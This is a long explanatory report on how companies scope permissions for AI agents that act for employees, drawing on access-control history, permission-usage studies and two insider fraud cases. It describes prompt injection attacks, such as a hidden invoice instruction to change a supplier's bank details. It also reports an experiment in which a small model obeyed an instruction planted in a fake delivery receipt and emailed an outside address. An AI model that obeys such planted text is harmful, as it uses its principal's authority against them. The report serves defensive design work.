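# Scoping permissions for AI agents across an enterprise workforce

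## How employees get permissions, and how an agent can act for them

The AI agents that companies now give employees are programs that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through other software on an employee's behalf. Depending on what its owner has connected it to, an agent can send an email, change a customer record, buy a software licence or delete a folder. A permission is the right of a person or program to perform a given action on a given resource, such as reading one folder or approving payments below a certain sum. Scoping an agent's permissions means deciding which actions it may perform, on which systems, on whose authority and for how long. Companies have made such decisions about people and ordinary programs for half a century, and they mostly use the same methods for agents.

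### Access for people

A company system checks two things when it receives a request. Authentication checks who is making the request. A clerk types a password and confirms the login on a phone, and the system accepts that the person at the keyboard is that clerk. Authorisation checks whether the request is allowed. When the clerk tries to open the payroll file, the payroll system looks up whether this clerk may read it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines both terms in a glossary that still reads as current. It also defines a "principal" as whatever a system grants authority to, which makes the principal the unit of accountability. The distinction between authentication and authorisation is easy to lose with agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program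 can present a valid credential and still have no authority for the particular thing it asks for.

A firm of 20,000 people usually manages permissions through role-based access control, because setting them person by person would be impractical. Permissions are attached to a role, such as "accounts payable clerk", and people are assigned to the role. Some systems add conditions, such as the size of a payment or the time of day. When someone joins, an entry in the personnel system typically creates an account and assigns the roles that go with the job. When they leave, the same system should trigger the account's closure.

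Permissions are harder to manage when an employee changes jobs. The new manager asks for the new role on day one, because the employee can't work without it. Nobody is in a hurry to remove the old role, and the old team may want the employee's help for a few more weeks. After ten years of such changes, an employee can hold many permissions that no current task requires, which security staff call privilege creep. The standard remedy is the access review, a periodic check in which a manager or system owner confirms or revokes each permission on a list. Its effectiveness is limited by how well the reviewer can tell which permissions the employee needs.

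Most of these permissions are also standing access, meaning the employee holds them all the time, whether or not a task needs them. A clerk who pays invoices on Tuesdays can also pay them at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Companies accept this partly because people work slowly, know roughly what their job is, and can be fired.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the rule that ought to prevent the pile-up. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every user and every program to operate with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", so that an accident or error would do less damage and there would be fewer programs to audit when someone suspected misuse. In their airline example, a reservations clerk may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A gate clerk may also print the passenger list for the flights in that clerk's charge. The airline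 might withhold the printing permission from reservations staff so that a police request for a passenger list reaches the right level of management.

Two more of the paper's eight principles bear on agents. Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object, which makes shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check suspect. Separation of privilege requires two keys held by different people, as with a bank's safe-deposit boxes. Requiring a second signature on large payments applies the same principle in an office. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight as warnings, not absolute rules. Later statements of least privilege added a time limit, under which an extra right lapses as soon as the action that needed it is complete. A task-scoped permission is one that a company grants for a single task and withdraws when the task ends.

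Least privilege doesn't help much if a program has authority from several sources and can't distinguish which one it is using. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes the classic case, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

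No single line of the code was wrong. The compiler acted for the customer when it wrote debugging output and for Tymshare when it wrote statistics, and it had no means of telling the operating system which of the two authorities it meant to use. Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and finds each one wanting. The compiler could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could refuse the whole directory, but some customers might have legitimate access to it. Tymshare did add a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, and soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's own answer was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would hand over a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have nothing to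 hand over. (Hardy was by then senior architect at a company whose operating system worked this way, so the essay is partly advocacy. The diagnosis has outlasted the product.)

### What an agent adds

An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that, for instance, search a mailbox, query a database or submit a payment. The language model receives a list of tool definitions and produces a structured request to use one of them. The program around the model executes the request and returns the result, which shapes the next step. Only this program accesses the payment system directly, using whatever credentials someone has given it. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat the tool call as the point where authorisation has to happen, which is complete mediation applied to agents. They cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026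 in repositories for one connection standard, the Model Context Protocol.

Ordinary business software calls other systems in an order a programmer set in advance, so a security team can read the code and list the permissions it needs. An agent works out its steps as it goes. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records on the company's own machines or send them to a hosted service. Either method produces the report, but the second discloses the records to another service, and permission to read a record doesn't necessarily include permission to disclose it. Completing the task therefore doesn't prove that the agent stayed within its authority.

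Prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider places instructions in material an agent reads to get the agent to follow them. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain an instruction in white type to change the supplier's bank account, and an agent with permission to edit supplier records might do it.

Surapani and colleagues class this as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content gains the authority of the human user. The case closely resembles Tymshare, but the agent is worse off in one respect. The compiler received its file name in a slot meant for file names, whereas an agent receives its employee's request and the supplier's invoice in one stream of text, and nothing in the form of the text reliably marks which parts carry authority.

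### One invoice, three ways to pay it

Suppose Novak, an accounts clerk, forwards a bill for £4,200 to an agent and writes "pay this invoice". Novak's role in the payment system lets him or her make payments of up to £10,000 and change suppliers' bank details. The way the agent holds its authority determines what the payment system receives.

The simplest method is impersonation, in which the agent acts with the employee's credentials, perhaps by working in a browser where Novak has already logged in. The payment system receives a request from Novak, checks Novak's role and pays. Its log reads "Novak paid invoice 1182" whether Novak or the agent made the payment, so an investigator with only that log cannot tell which of them acted. Impersonation needs almost no setup and works with old systems, and closing Novak's account should also cut off the agent's access. But the agent can do everything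 Novak can, including editing the bank details.

With delegation, Novak grants some authority to an agent that the company identifies separately. Novak logs in and approves a limited grant, such as payments up to £5,000 until the end of the day. The company's login service then issues a token, a digital credential that a program presents to a service to show what it may do. The payment system checks that the token is genuine and that the grant covers the payment. It should also check that Novak still has the right to make the payment. A token that names only Novak produces much the same log as impersonation, while one that names both parties allows an entry such as "payment agent, for Novak, paid invoice 1182". If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to change the bank details and the agent tries to follow it, the request fails because the grant doesn't cover it.

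That last result assumes the payment system offers a grant as narrow as "payments up to £5,000". According to Zhou and Zhang, current industry standards for connecting agents handle only identity and coarse scopes. If the narrowest grant on offer is "read and write everything in payments", the token gives the agent all the access Novak has to the payment system. Delegation chains also tend to get longer. Novak's agent may hand part of the job to a second agent that specialises in matching invoices to orders, so the chain runs from employee to agent to second agent to payment system. Some token designs use cryptography to ensure that each link can only narrow the authority it passes on.

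The remaining option is to give the agent its own identity, with a separate account and role. The payment system receives a request from "accounts-agent-07", checks that account's role and pays. The log records "accounts-agent-07 paid invoice 1182" and doesn't name Novak unless the designers pass the name along in an extra field. A company can make this account's role narrower than any human's, include it in access reviews, and switch it off without locking Novak out. The danger is the one Hardy described. If the account may pay up to £50,000 and an intern can send the agent a message, the intern can request payments through it that the payment system would refuse from the intern directly. And because the account doesn't belong to a person, it stays open after Novak leaves unless someone remembers to close it.

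Real agents mix these methods. One agent might use Novak's browser session for an old finance system, a token for email and its own account for the ticket queue. The agent's effective authority is then what matters, meaning everything it can cause to happen, directly or through tools, tokens and other agents. This is hard to determine. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that to find out whether a user called O'Hara can reach a file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. An agent that can reset passwords, or ask an agent with more access for help, requires the same series of checks.

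### Why one agent per employee is a different problem

Companies already run software under its own accounts. A nightly job that pays approved invoices, for example, has one account and one fixed task, and the engineers who maintain it can say what each permission is for. Giving every employee an agent would greatly increase the number of permissions to track. Business Today's *Cisco to roll out AI agents to all 90,000 employees from August* (2026) described plans to give each employee a personal agent. If each agent connected to only ten systems, Cisco would have 900,000 grants to track, on top of the permissions its employees already hold.

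The tasks vary too. The same agent may summarise contracts on Monday and book flights on Tuesday, so nobody can write its permission list in advance the way an engineer can for the nightly job. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at the security company Illumio, says in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) that firms which give an agent all of an employee's permissions plan to tighten them once they understand the agent, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells tools for restricting access and has an interest in the point, but it matches what already happens when people change jobs.

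An engineer usually grants permissions to a central automation. With a personal agent, the person granting them may be a marketing manager looking at a consent screen, who knows the work well but has little idea what "full access to files" lets a program do. The security team has the opposite problem, because it understands the access but knows little about the work. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which a manager at a Canadian healthcare company described uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications, and said that blocking access doesn't work.

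### How many staff have agents, and how often agents act without sign-off

In October 2026 Uber began giving OpenAI's ChatGPT Work agent to more than 30,000 staff after a pilot with 1,000, according to *Uber gives more than 30,000 staff OpenAI's ChatGPT Work agent* (Constantin, 2026). McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026, and ITPro reports that only about two in ten said their organisations were scaling agents across the business, compared with 47% for chatbots. The shares within single departments were lower, at 12% for IT and 3% for manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

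Polls of workers use better samples but mostly cover AI in general. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a tracking poll on the firm's own randomly recruited panel, found in August 2026 that 16% of US employees used AI daily and 32% at least a few times a week. A March poll by the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found that 8% of AI users had used an agent in the past week, as NBC News reported, though that figure is probably out of date given the roll-outs since. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports their July poll of 1,106 workers, 20% of whom said AI had taken over at least one task that used to go to a coworker or contractor. Workers used two-thirds of AI outputs with minor edits at most, which hints that they may not check an agent's actions closely.

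The surveys seem to contradict each other on human approval. Zorz reports that 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Nandakumara's role in explaining the results suggests that Illumio paid for the survey. Pogorelec reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. For each of five kinds of AI, between 54% and 59% said their systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. The research firm Vanson Bourne ran that survey, and Avanade, an IT consultancy whose chief executive comments on it, probably sponsored it. The five kinds include text generators and older process automation, so the figures don't cover only agents.

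Other surveys found much more caution. In a survey by the research arm of PYMNTS, a payments publisher, every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms restricted agents to looking things up (*Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions*, 2026). In June, Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site, published a survey of 1,100 technology workers, most of whose organisations still limited what agents could do alone (Salivio, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, 2026).

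Much of the disagreement probably comes from the wording. A company belongs in Zorz's 70% if it has dropped human approval for some decisions, and the same company can truthfully say that it limits its agents. Wording also affects answers about changes to production systems, the live software a business runs on. Roughly three in ten of Zorz's respondents would let an agent make such changes with nobody checking. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a figure of 56% from an August survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. That survey asked only organisations that already deploy autonomous agents, asked about "certain" changes that had passed automated tests, and included firms that plan to allow such changes within a year. VentureBeat's July figure was 75%. Opinion doesn't usually move 19 points in a month, and a different mix of respondents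 could account for some of the fall.

All these percentages count respondents, and none gives the share of agents' actions that go ahead without a person's approval. Many companies would struggle to supply that number. In Zorz's survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI reaches their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) summarises a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders that the accountancy and consulting firm EY conducted with Oxford Economics. In that survey, 41% said their agents could make or approve material business decisions, and 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery in place across most or all of their agents. Companies that sell security products or advice have a reason to publish gaps like these, so the exact sizes deserve some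 doubt. Most respondents in Zorz's survey also agreed that limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat, but when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter picked an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least chosen option. This result is harder to attribute to salesmanship because it concerns what companies choose to do.

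## How much access goes unused: a study of 2.4 million workers

An agent that works with an employee's credentials starts with every permission that employee has built up. Few companies know how many that is. The security writer Schneier (2009) says in *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* that organisations generally don't know who holds which role, and neither do the employees or their bosses.

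### How permissions pile up

Workers change roles often. Schneier reports that Eric Johnson, a business-school researcher at Dartmouth, followed a group of 3,000 people who made 1,000 role changes in three months, an average of one change per person every nine months.

Johnson also worked on *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, 2007), a field study for which the team visited retail and investment banks. Some of them spent three weeks inside one investment bank's security group. The study gives the example of an accounts clerk who is promoted but keeps the permission to write cheques, so as to help out at busy times. Suppose the new job lets the clerk edit or delete the cheque records. Each permission was granted for a sensible reason, but together they let the clerk steal money and erase the trace.

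Copying one worker's permissions to another makes this worse. The large investment banks had thousands of systems and millions of permissions, so working out what a newcomer needed was very hard. A common shortcut was to copy the permissions of the "most well-endowed person in the department", which also gave the newcomer any permissions left over from that person's earlier jobs.

Temporary access persists because nobody is responsible for ending it. An employee needs access to finish a project or run one report, IT grants it, and nobody tells IT when the work is done. If the employee has several bosses, there may be no manager who can tell IT whether the access is still needed. Sinclair and colleagues heard of data stores where 50–90% of the people with access could also reach information they no longer needed. People chose which examples to mention, so the share may be lower in a typical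 data store.

The two possible mistakes also have very unequal consequences for the person deciding. An employee who lacks a permission can't work and complains within the hour, whereas nobody complains about having too much access. Suppose, using invented numbers, that removing an old permission has a 5% chance of costing a colleague a day's work worth £300, and keeping it has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a £5 million loss. The expected cost is £15 for removing it and £5 for keeping it, before counting the administrator's time. Keeping it is rational on those numbers, but removing it would be rational if the chance of a loss were ten times higher.

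### What Oso and Cyera counted

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, a joint study with Cyera published in March 2026, compares the permissions workers held with the ones they used over 90 days. Oso sells software for controlling permissions, and Cyera sells data security. The study covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, an average of 1,500 per worker. Workers used 4% of their permissions and accessed 9% of the sensitive data available to them. Of these workers, 31% could modify or delete sensitive data.

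The first two figures use different measures. For permission use, a permission is one type of action on one type of resource, and it counts as used if the worker uses it at least once. Resource access is the share of individual records people open out of all those they could open.

Suppose Novak, an accounts clerk, can read, edit, delete and export the records of the company's 1,000 suppliers. In 90 days Novak opens 20 records and corrects five of them. Novak has used two of the four permissions, so permission use is 50%, but resource access is only 2%. A colleague with the same role exports the whole list once and does nothing else, so the colleague's permission use is 25% and resource access is 100%. The company could trim Novak's access by removing "delete" and "export" from the role. Reducing the number of records Novak can open is harder, because someone has to decide which suppliers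 are Novak's.

The 31% figure is the share of workers who can modify or delete sensitive data, not the share who do. Some of them need that access for their jobs, as a payroll clerk does to modify salaries, so the figure is better read as a rough count of who could do serious damage. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) garbles it slightly, stating that 13% of the workforce can reach regulated data and 31% can modify or delete "it". That is impossible, because anyone who can modify data can also reach it. Oso's version, in which the 31% refers to the wider category of sensitive data, makes sense.

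Both companies blame the way firms set up their software. More than 80% of the access they examined came through static profiles, which are fixed bundles of permissions that administrators assign as a unit. Much of the detail comes from Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records. Its maker recommends minimal profiles with smaller sets of permissions added on top. In many organisations, around 5% of users had administrator rights, but in some nearly 30% did.

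### How far to trust the 4%

The 4% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Oso also reports that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers take any action, and that those who do use 17% of their permissions. If every account held the same number of permissions, workers would use about 0.7% of them (4% of 17%), not 4%. The figures could still be consistent if active workers hold far more permissions than inactive ones, or if a few popular applications account for most of the activity. Neither company says which is the case.

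Much of the unused 96% is probably made up of accounts nobody opens, with a smaller part coming from surplus permissions in the tools people use every day. Companies can close the unused accounts, but removing the surplus permissions means redesigning roles. For an agent that works in the handful of applications its employee uses, the 17% is probably the better guide, and it still leaves 83% unused.

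The 2.4 million may not all be workers. An earlier version of Oso's report page called them "end users across production applications" and defined a user broadly enough to include services and AI agents.

Both companies profit from alarm about permissions, and Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, writes in *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* that he promised staff he would shave his head if business software turned out not to be grossly over-permissioned. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but it does affect how Oso interprets them. Oso concludes from the 9% figure that workers have ten times the access they need, which assumes that nobody needed access to the records that went unopened. A support team, for example, needs access to every customer's record because it can't know who will call.

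The organisations in the sample already pay for tools to manage access and data risk. Neray thinks the gap at the average company is "almost certainly worse". That's plausible, but companies also buy such tools because they have a lot of permissions to manage, so the gap in the sample could be either smaller or larger than average.

The 90-day window also makes some needed permissions look dormant. If an accountant uses a permission once a year to close the books, a randomly placed 90-day window has about a three-in-four chance of missing it. Emergency permissions, such as the right to restore a system from backup, may go unused for years. Cyera's claim that companies can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing" is therefore too strong. A safer conclusion is that much of this access needn't be standing access, and that people could request it when they need it. A wrong guess about who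 needs what would then cause a delay.

### Earlier figures for cloud accounts and GitHub

Cyera calls this the first empirical study of how people use enterprise permissions, but Microsoft had already published figures on permission use in cloud computing. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite Microsoft's finding that identities used 1% of their permissions, along with a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had too many. The original sources of these two numbers measured quite different things, so the numbers are weaker confirmation of Oso's 96% than they appear.

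The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which draws on more than 500 risk assessments and promotes Microsoft's own product for managing permissions. The report counts both people and software as "identities", and software identities outnumbered people ten to one. More than half of all identities were "super admins", with access to everything. The percentage depends heavily on how finely the cloud companies divide their permissions. The main cloud platforms offered over 40,000 permissions between them, so an administrator who had them all and used 400 in a quarter, which would be heavy use, would still score 1%. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) gives 2%, based on 209 million identities, but the two samples differ, so the change may not mean much.

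GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code, and a workflow is a script that automatically builds, tests or publishes a project there. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows. By default, every workflow could write to its project's code, and only about 900 contained the line that changes this. The researchers counted the other 99.8% as over-privileged, without observing which permissions the workflows used.

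That line was also very new. GitHub introduced it in April 2021 (GitHub, 2021), and the researchers chose repositories based on activity up to July. They looked for repositories where a workflow had already acted through GitHub's automated account, and some of those workflows presumably needed write access. The 99.8% is best read as the share of programmers who had left a default unchanged.

GitHub (2023) then made read-only access the default for new organisations and repositories, but left existing ones unchanged. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of a much smaller sample still omitted the permissions line. Since the change, a workflow without that line may well be read-only, so the 71.2% figure doesn't measure how many had excess access. The better default fixed part of the problem for people who never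 opened the settings. Limiting the permissions an agent requests by default when an employee first connects it would probably help in the same way.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, came closer to measuring need. They automatically analyzed the source code of 789 open-source applications, each made of small programs that run on Amazon's cloud, to work out which permissions each program required. They then compared these with the permissions the developers had granted and found that 47.7% of the applications had more than they needed.

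The average application nevertheless held 419 permissions and needed fewer than two. Wildcards explain most of this gap. A developer who doesn't want to list individual permissions can write a single line that grants every action on a service, which for Amazon's file storage means 106 actions. The excess was there from the first day, so "privilege creep" is the wrong name for it.

Reading the code also solves the year-end problem, because a permission that a program needs only once a year is always visible in its code. But the method doesn't work for employees, or for agents that decide their steps as they go.

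### Whether agents will use the dormant permissions

In the press release for Oso's study, *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), the companies predict that agents "will exercise every capability available to them", but the study didn't measure this. Oso's report compares a human team that opens 9% of records in 90 days with an agent that gets to 100% in seconds, and labels the comparison "Illustrative — not a direct finding". The label is fair, but the comparison is still lopsided, because 9% is what people opened while 100% is what an agent could open, and people could open 100% too. In the trade press, SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* omits the label and states as fact that giving agents excess privileges activates the dormant 96%.

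The prediction combines three claims of very different strength. By definition, impersonation makes all of an employee's permissions available to the agent, so that claim needs no data. It's also plausible that agents will use more of those permissions than employees do, since they work faster and, as Parkinson and colleagues note, often choose a more powerful tool than the task requires. It's much harder to believe that agents will use all of them, since an agent that summarises contracts, for example, has no obvious reason to reassign sales territories.

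Microsoft's 2023 figures give some reason to doubt that running fast and continuously leads a program to use all the access it has. Ordinary software can also run around the clock at machine speed, yet software identities used less than 5% of their permissions, and over 80% of these identities were inactive. Agents differ from ordinary software because they choose their own steps and outsiders can influence those choices.

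*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the authority an agent is granted from the authority it can reach and the authority it exercises. In a simulated case of outside influence, a small language model, Qwen2 7B, had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the exchange. After the approved reply went out, the model received a fake delivery receipt containing a request to send a second message to an outside address. The second message went out in all nine runs where the permission to send was still open. In three runs where each permission expired after its step, it never went out, and the model still finished its task every time.

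The nine out of nine result comes from one small model and one task, so it doesn't show how often current agents would make this mistake. The expiry rule also depended on knowing in advance what each step needed, which a real company wouldn't know. Still, one leftover permission was enough to cause the harm, and the agent used it without any exploring, because it followed an instruction in a piece of text. An agent could leave 95% of its permissions unused for a year and still send that message, so the share of permissions an agent uses is a poor measure of the danger.

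Neray argues that agents lack the slowness and judgement that made excess access tolerable in employees, which is a better argument than the press release's. In the invented calculation above, this would mean that agents raise the chance or the size of a loss, which strengthens the case for removing old permissions even if agents never use most of them. How much it strengthens the case is unknown. Measuring that would require comparing the logs of agents and employees who hold the same permissions, and counting harmful actions as well as permissions used.

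## Two insider incidents: Société Générale in 2008 and the Opexus deletions in 2025

Slowness and judgement don't restrain every employee either. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on bets that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had hidden. On 18 February 2025 the US software company Opexus fired two brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, and about an hour later some 96 government databases had been deleted. Kerviel and the Akhters were insiders, people who misuse access that their employer gave them. An agent that works with an employee's permissions is in a similar position in some respects.

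### How Kerviel hid his bets

Kerviel joined the bank in 2000 and worked in its middle offices, the departments that record and check traders' deals, until he became a trader in 2005. The bank offset the risk on the products his desk handled, so market moves should have made little difference, and his job did not include betting on the market's direction.

Kerviel did it anyway, mostly with index futures, contracts whose value follows a stock-market index. According to Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal inspectors, he hid these bets behind fictitious trades in the opposite direction. For example, if he had bought €1 billion of futures, a fictitious sale of the same size would bring the net position in the bank's systems back to about zero. The desk's €125 million limit applied to the net position. His manager checked the net position as required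 and saw nothing wrong.

A fictitious trade has nobody on the other side, so the bank discovers it when it tries to confirm the trade. Kerviel chose types of trade that the bank checked late. It confirmed trades with a distant start date only a few days before they began, and it reconciled trades with one of its own subsidiaries once a month. He cancelled each fake before the check and entered another. The inspectors counted 947 fakes of this type and 115 more that hid profits by pretending to buy and sell the same shares at different prices. He also made at least nine false entries as provisions, which are corrections to a trader's reported earnings, and the bank checked these only at the end of the month.

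Kerviel's hidden position passed €30 billion in July 2007. He unwound it, built another, and ended the year with a concealed profit of about €1.5 billion. In the first weeks of January 2008 he bet €49 billion on rising markets, and the bank lost €6.4 billion closing the position.

### Leftover access or knowledge of the controls

Popular accounts differ on what Kerviel retained from his time in the middle office. The CFO's *Trade secrets* reports that he could still access the back-office systems through his old log-ins, while *Back-office savvy aided SG fraud* emphasizes his knowledge of the bank's procedures.

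On 27 January 2008, Société Générale first accused Kerviel of misappropriating colleagues' access codes to cancel trades, in its *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008). Less than four weeks later, the inspectors withdrew the evidence for this. Their interim findings, attached to the bank's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), attributed seven suspected incidents to a misreading of the data. By May they had found no case in which he used another person's ID without that person's knowledge. The retraction is easier to believe because stolen codes would have been a more comfortable explanation for the bank.

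Some of his access was too broad, however. Provisions were normally a job for trading assistants, but the software didn't stop traders from entering them. The accountancy firm PwC (2008), which reviewed the bank's controls for its board, lists among the remedies an end to traders' "write access" in middle-office applications. That would have made little difference here. Seven of the nine fraudulent provisions went in under the ID of Kerviel's trading assistant, so a barrier against traders could have blocked two at most. (The assistant also entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The inspectors suspected collusion, but the criminal investigation prevented them from questioning him, and they left the matter to the courts.)

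Kerviel's knowledge of the bank's checks therefore mattered more than his leftover access. Nearly everything he did relied on the ability to enter and cancel trades, which a trader needs. He knew when each check happened, and he varied his fake trades so that he rarely had to explain himself to the same people twice. An access review that removed every permission left from his middle-office years would have barely affected the scheme. Requiring a second person to approve cancellations would have hindered him more, but the bank had no controls on cancelled trades at the time.

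### What the bank did with 74 alerts

The inspectors searched for emails in which a control department had noticed something odd about Kerviel's trades. They found 74 such alerts, of which 39 had a direct link to the fraud, 25 an indirect link and 10 no established link. In June 2007, for instance, accountants found discrepancies of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's books and its subsidiary's.

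Control staff usually asked for an explanation and got one, sometimes backed by one of seven forged emails. Kerviel then cancelled or corrected the trade, the discrepancy disappeared, and staff closed the matter. The inspectors found only three cases in which staff had broken the procedures, because the procedures didn't require anyone to verify the explanation or tell a superior. PwC concluded that the bank had confused resolving a discrepancy with checking that the explanation for it was true. Nobody was responsible for collecting alerts from the various departments, either.

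Supervision was also poor. Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and nobody replaced him for two and a half months. In March Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main trading account. The next manager had no trading background and didn't check the database of the day's trades. The inspectors believe that checking it would have exposed the fraud. In November the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to ask about Kerviel's trading, including a purchase of 6,000 futures in two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion. The bank's compliance staff passed on his explanations.

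Mediapart reports that Kerviel has always insisted his superiors knew, and that they denied this to investigators. Société Générale's later summary of the case quotes his earlier admission that he hid his positions with fictitious trades. The bank's own inspectors had some incentive to find that it had been deceived, though they also harshly criticized its managers.

The bank finally caught Kerviel because it had a copy of the data that he couldn't change. In early January 2008 he reassigned eight fictitious trades from the subsidiary to an outside broker. On 7 January the risk department's daily report showed an alarming exposure to that broker. An employee asked Kerviel about it and later admitted she hadn't understood his answer. When he cancelled the trades on 9 January, the alert disappeared and the risk department considered the problem solved.

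But on 8 January a file containing the eight trades had gone to the accountants who work out how much capital the bank must hold. A week later their figures came out far too high. The front-office support team told them the trades had been cancelled, but the accountants still had to explain the figures. They questioned Kerviel, couldn't make sense of his answers and kept asking. On 18 January he named a different bank as the counterparty and produced a forged confirmation. The next day Société Générale contacted that bank, which didn't recognise the trades.

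An agent that can both create and cancel entries could make a discrepancy disappear in the same way, perhaps without intending to deceive. A log that the agent can't edit would preserve the evidence, but someone would still have to investigate the discrepancy even after it had disappeared.

### The Opexus deletions

Opexus supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. It is "Company-1" in court papers, but CyberScoop and Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025) name it as Opexus. Muneeb Akhter started there in October 2023 and his brother Sohaib in March 2024. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers and had been sentenced to prison. When Opexus discovered Sohaib's conviction, it fired both brothers in an online meeting.

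The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives the order of events that afternoon. All the times are approximate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 pm | Opexus has fired the brothers. It disables Sohaib's Windows account, and his remote connection no longer works. |
| 4:55 pm | Sohaib tries to get into the network and fails. Muneeb gets in and tells Sohaib he is still connected. |
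| 4:56 pm | Muneeb blocks other users from changing an agency's database, then deletes it. |
| 4:58 pm | Muneeb deletes a live Department of Homeland Security database. |
| 4:59 pm | Muneeb asks an AI tool how to clear system logs after deleting databases. |
| 5:52 pm | The deletions end, with about 96 databases gone. |
| 6:22 pm | Muneeb starts copying 1,805 files of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from a company laptop to a USB drive. |

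That is one database every 35 seconds. Many of the databases held freedom-of-information records, and some held sensitive investigative files. Other accounts give different and less precise timings than the indictment. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that the deletions took place during the dismissal call, and the Justice Department's press release *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* says they lasted "several hours".

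Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. A jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May of password trafficking, illegal possession of firearms and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. He faces up to 21 years in prison. The court first set his sentencing for 9 September. By July the case page listed only a hearing on 16 December 2026, with no indication of which brother it was for, so the September date has probably moved.

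Opexus closed only one brother's account in time. Closing both at 4:50 would presumably have saved the databases, but it wouldn't have protected everything else. On 1 February, more than two weeks before the dismissal, Muneeb had asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the EEOC. Sohaib looked it up in the EEOC's database, where he could evidently read it in plain text, and somebody then used it to get into that person's email. The files Muneeb copied that evening were on a laptop in his possession, so closing his network account wouldn't have protected them either.

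The indictment doesn't describe Muneeb's duties, so it's hard to tell whether he needed the power to delete databases belonging to several agencies. Even if he did, he didn't need to be able to delete them alone. Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys, held by different people, would have stopped him even if nobody had closed his account.

### How common insider misuse is

The 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, the US telecoms company, put about 6% of some 12,000 confirmed breaches under "privilege misuse", meaning the unapproved or malicious use of legitimate privileges. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have been disclosed. Kerviel's fraud wouldn't count, and neither would the deletion of 96 databases on its own, although the Akhters' taking of files would.

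The 6% is a share of breaches, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular employee will misuse access. That chance must be small. In Oso's study, 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data, and companies would hardly survive if many of them did so maliciously. Société Générale's inspectors looked for Kerviel's techniques across the bank's equity, bond and currency trading on three continents and found no second case, though they wouldn't have noticed a fraud that used other techniques.

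Companies can't assume that agents will be as well behaved. The low rate among employees depends partly on things that agents don't have.

### Where the comparison with agents holds

The problem of valid access applies fully to AI agents. The bank's software accepted Kerviel's fictitious trades because he was a trader, and Opexus's servers ran Muneeb's commands because his account still worked. A payment system has no better basis for rejecting a request from an agent that uses Novak's credentials.

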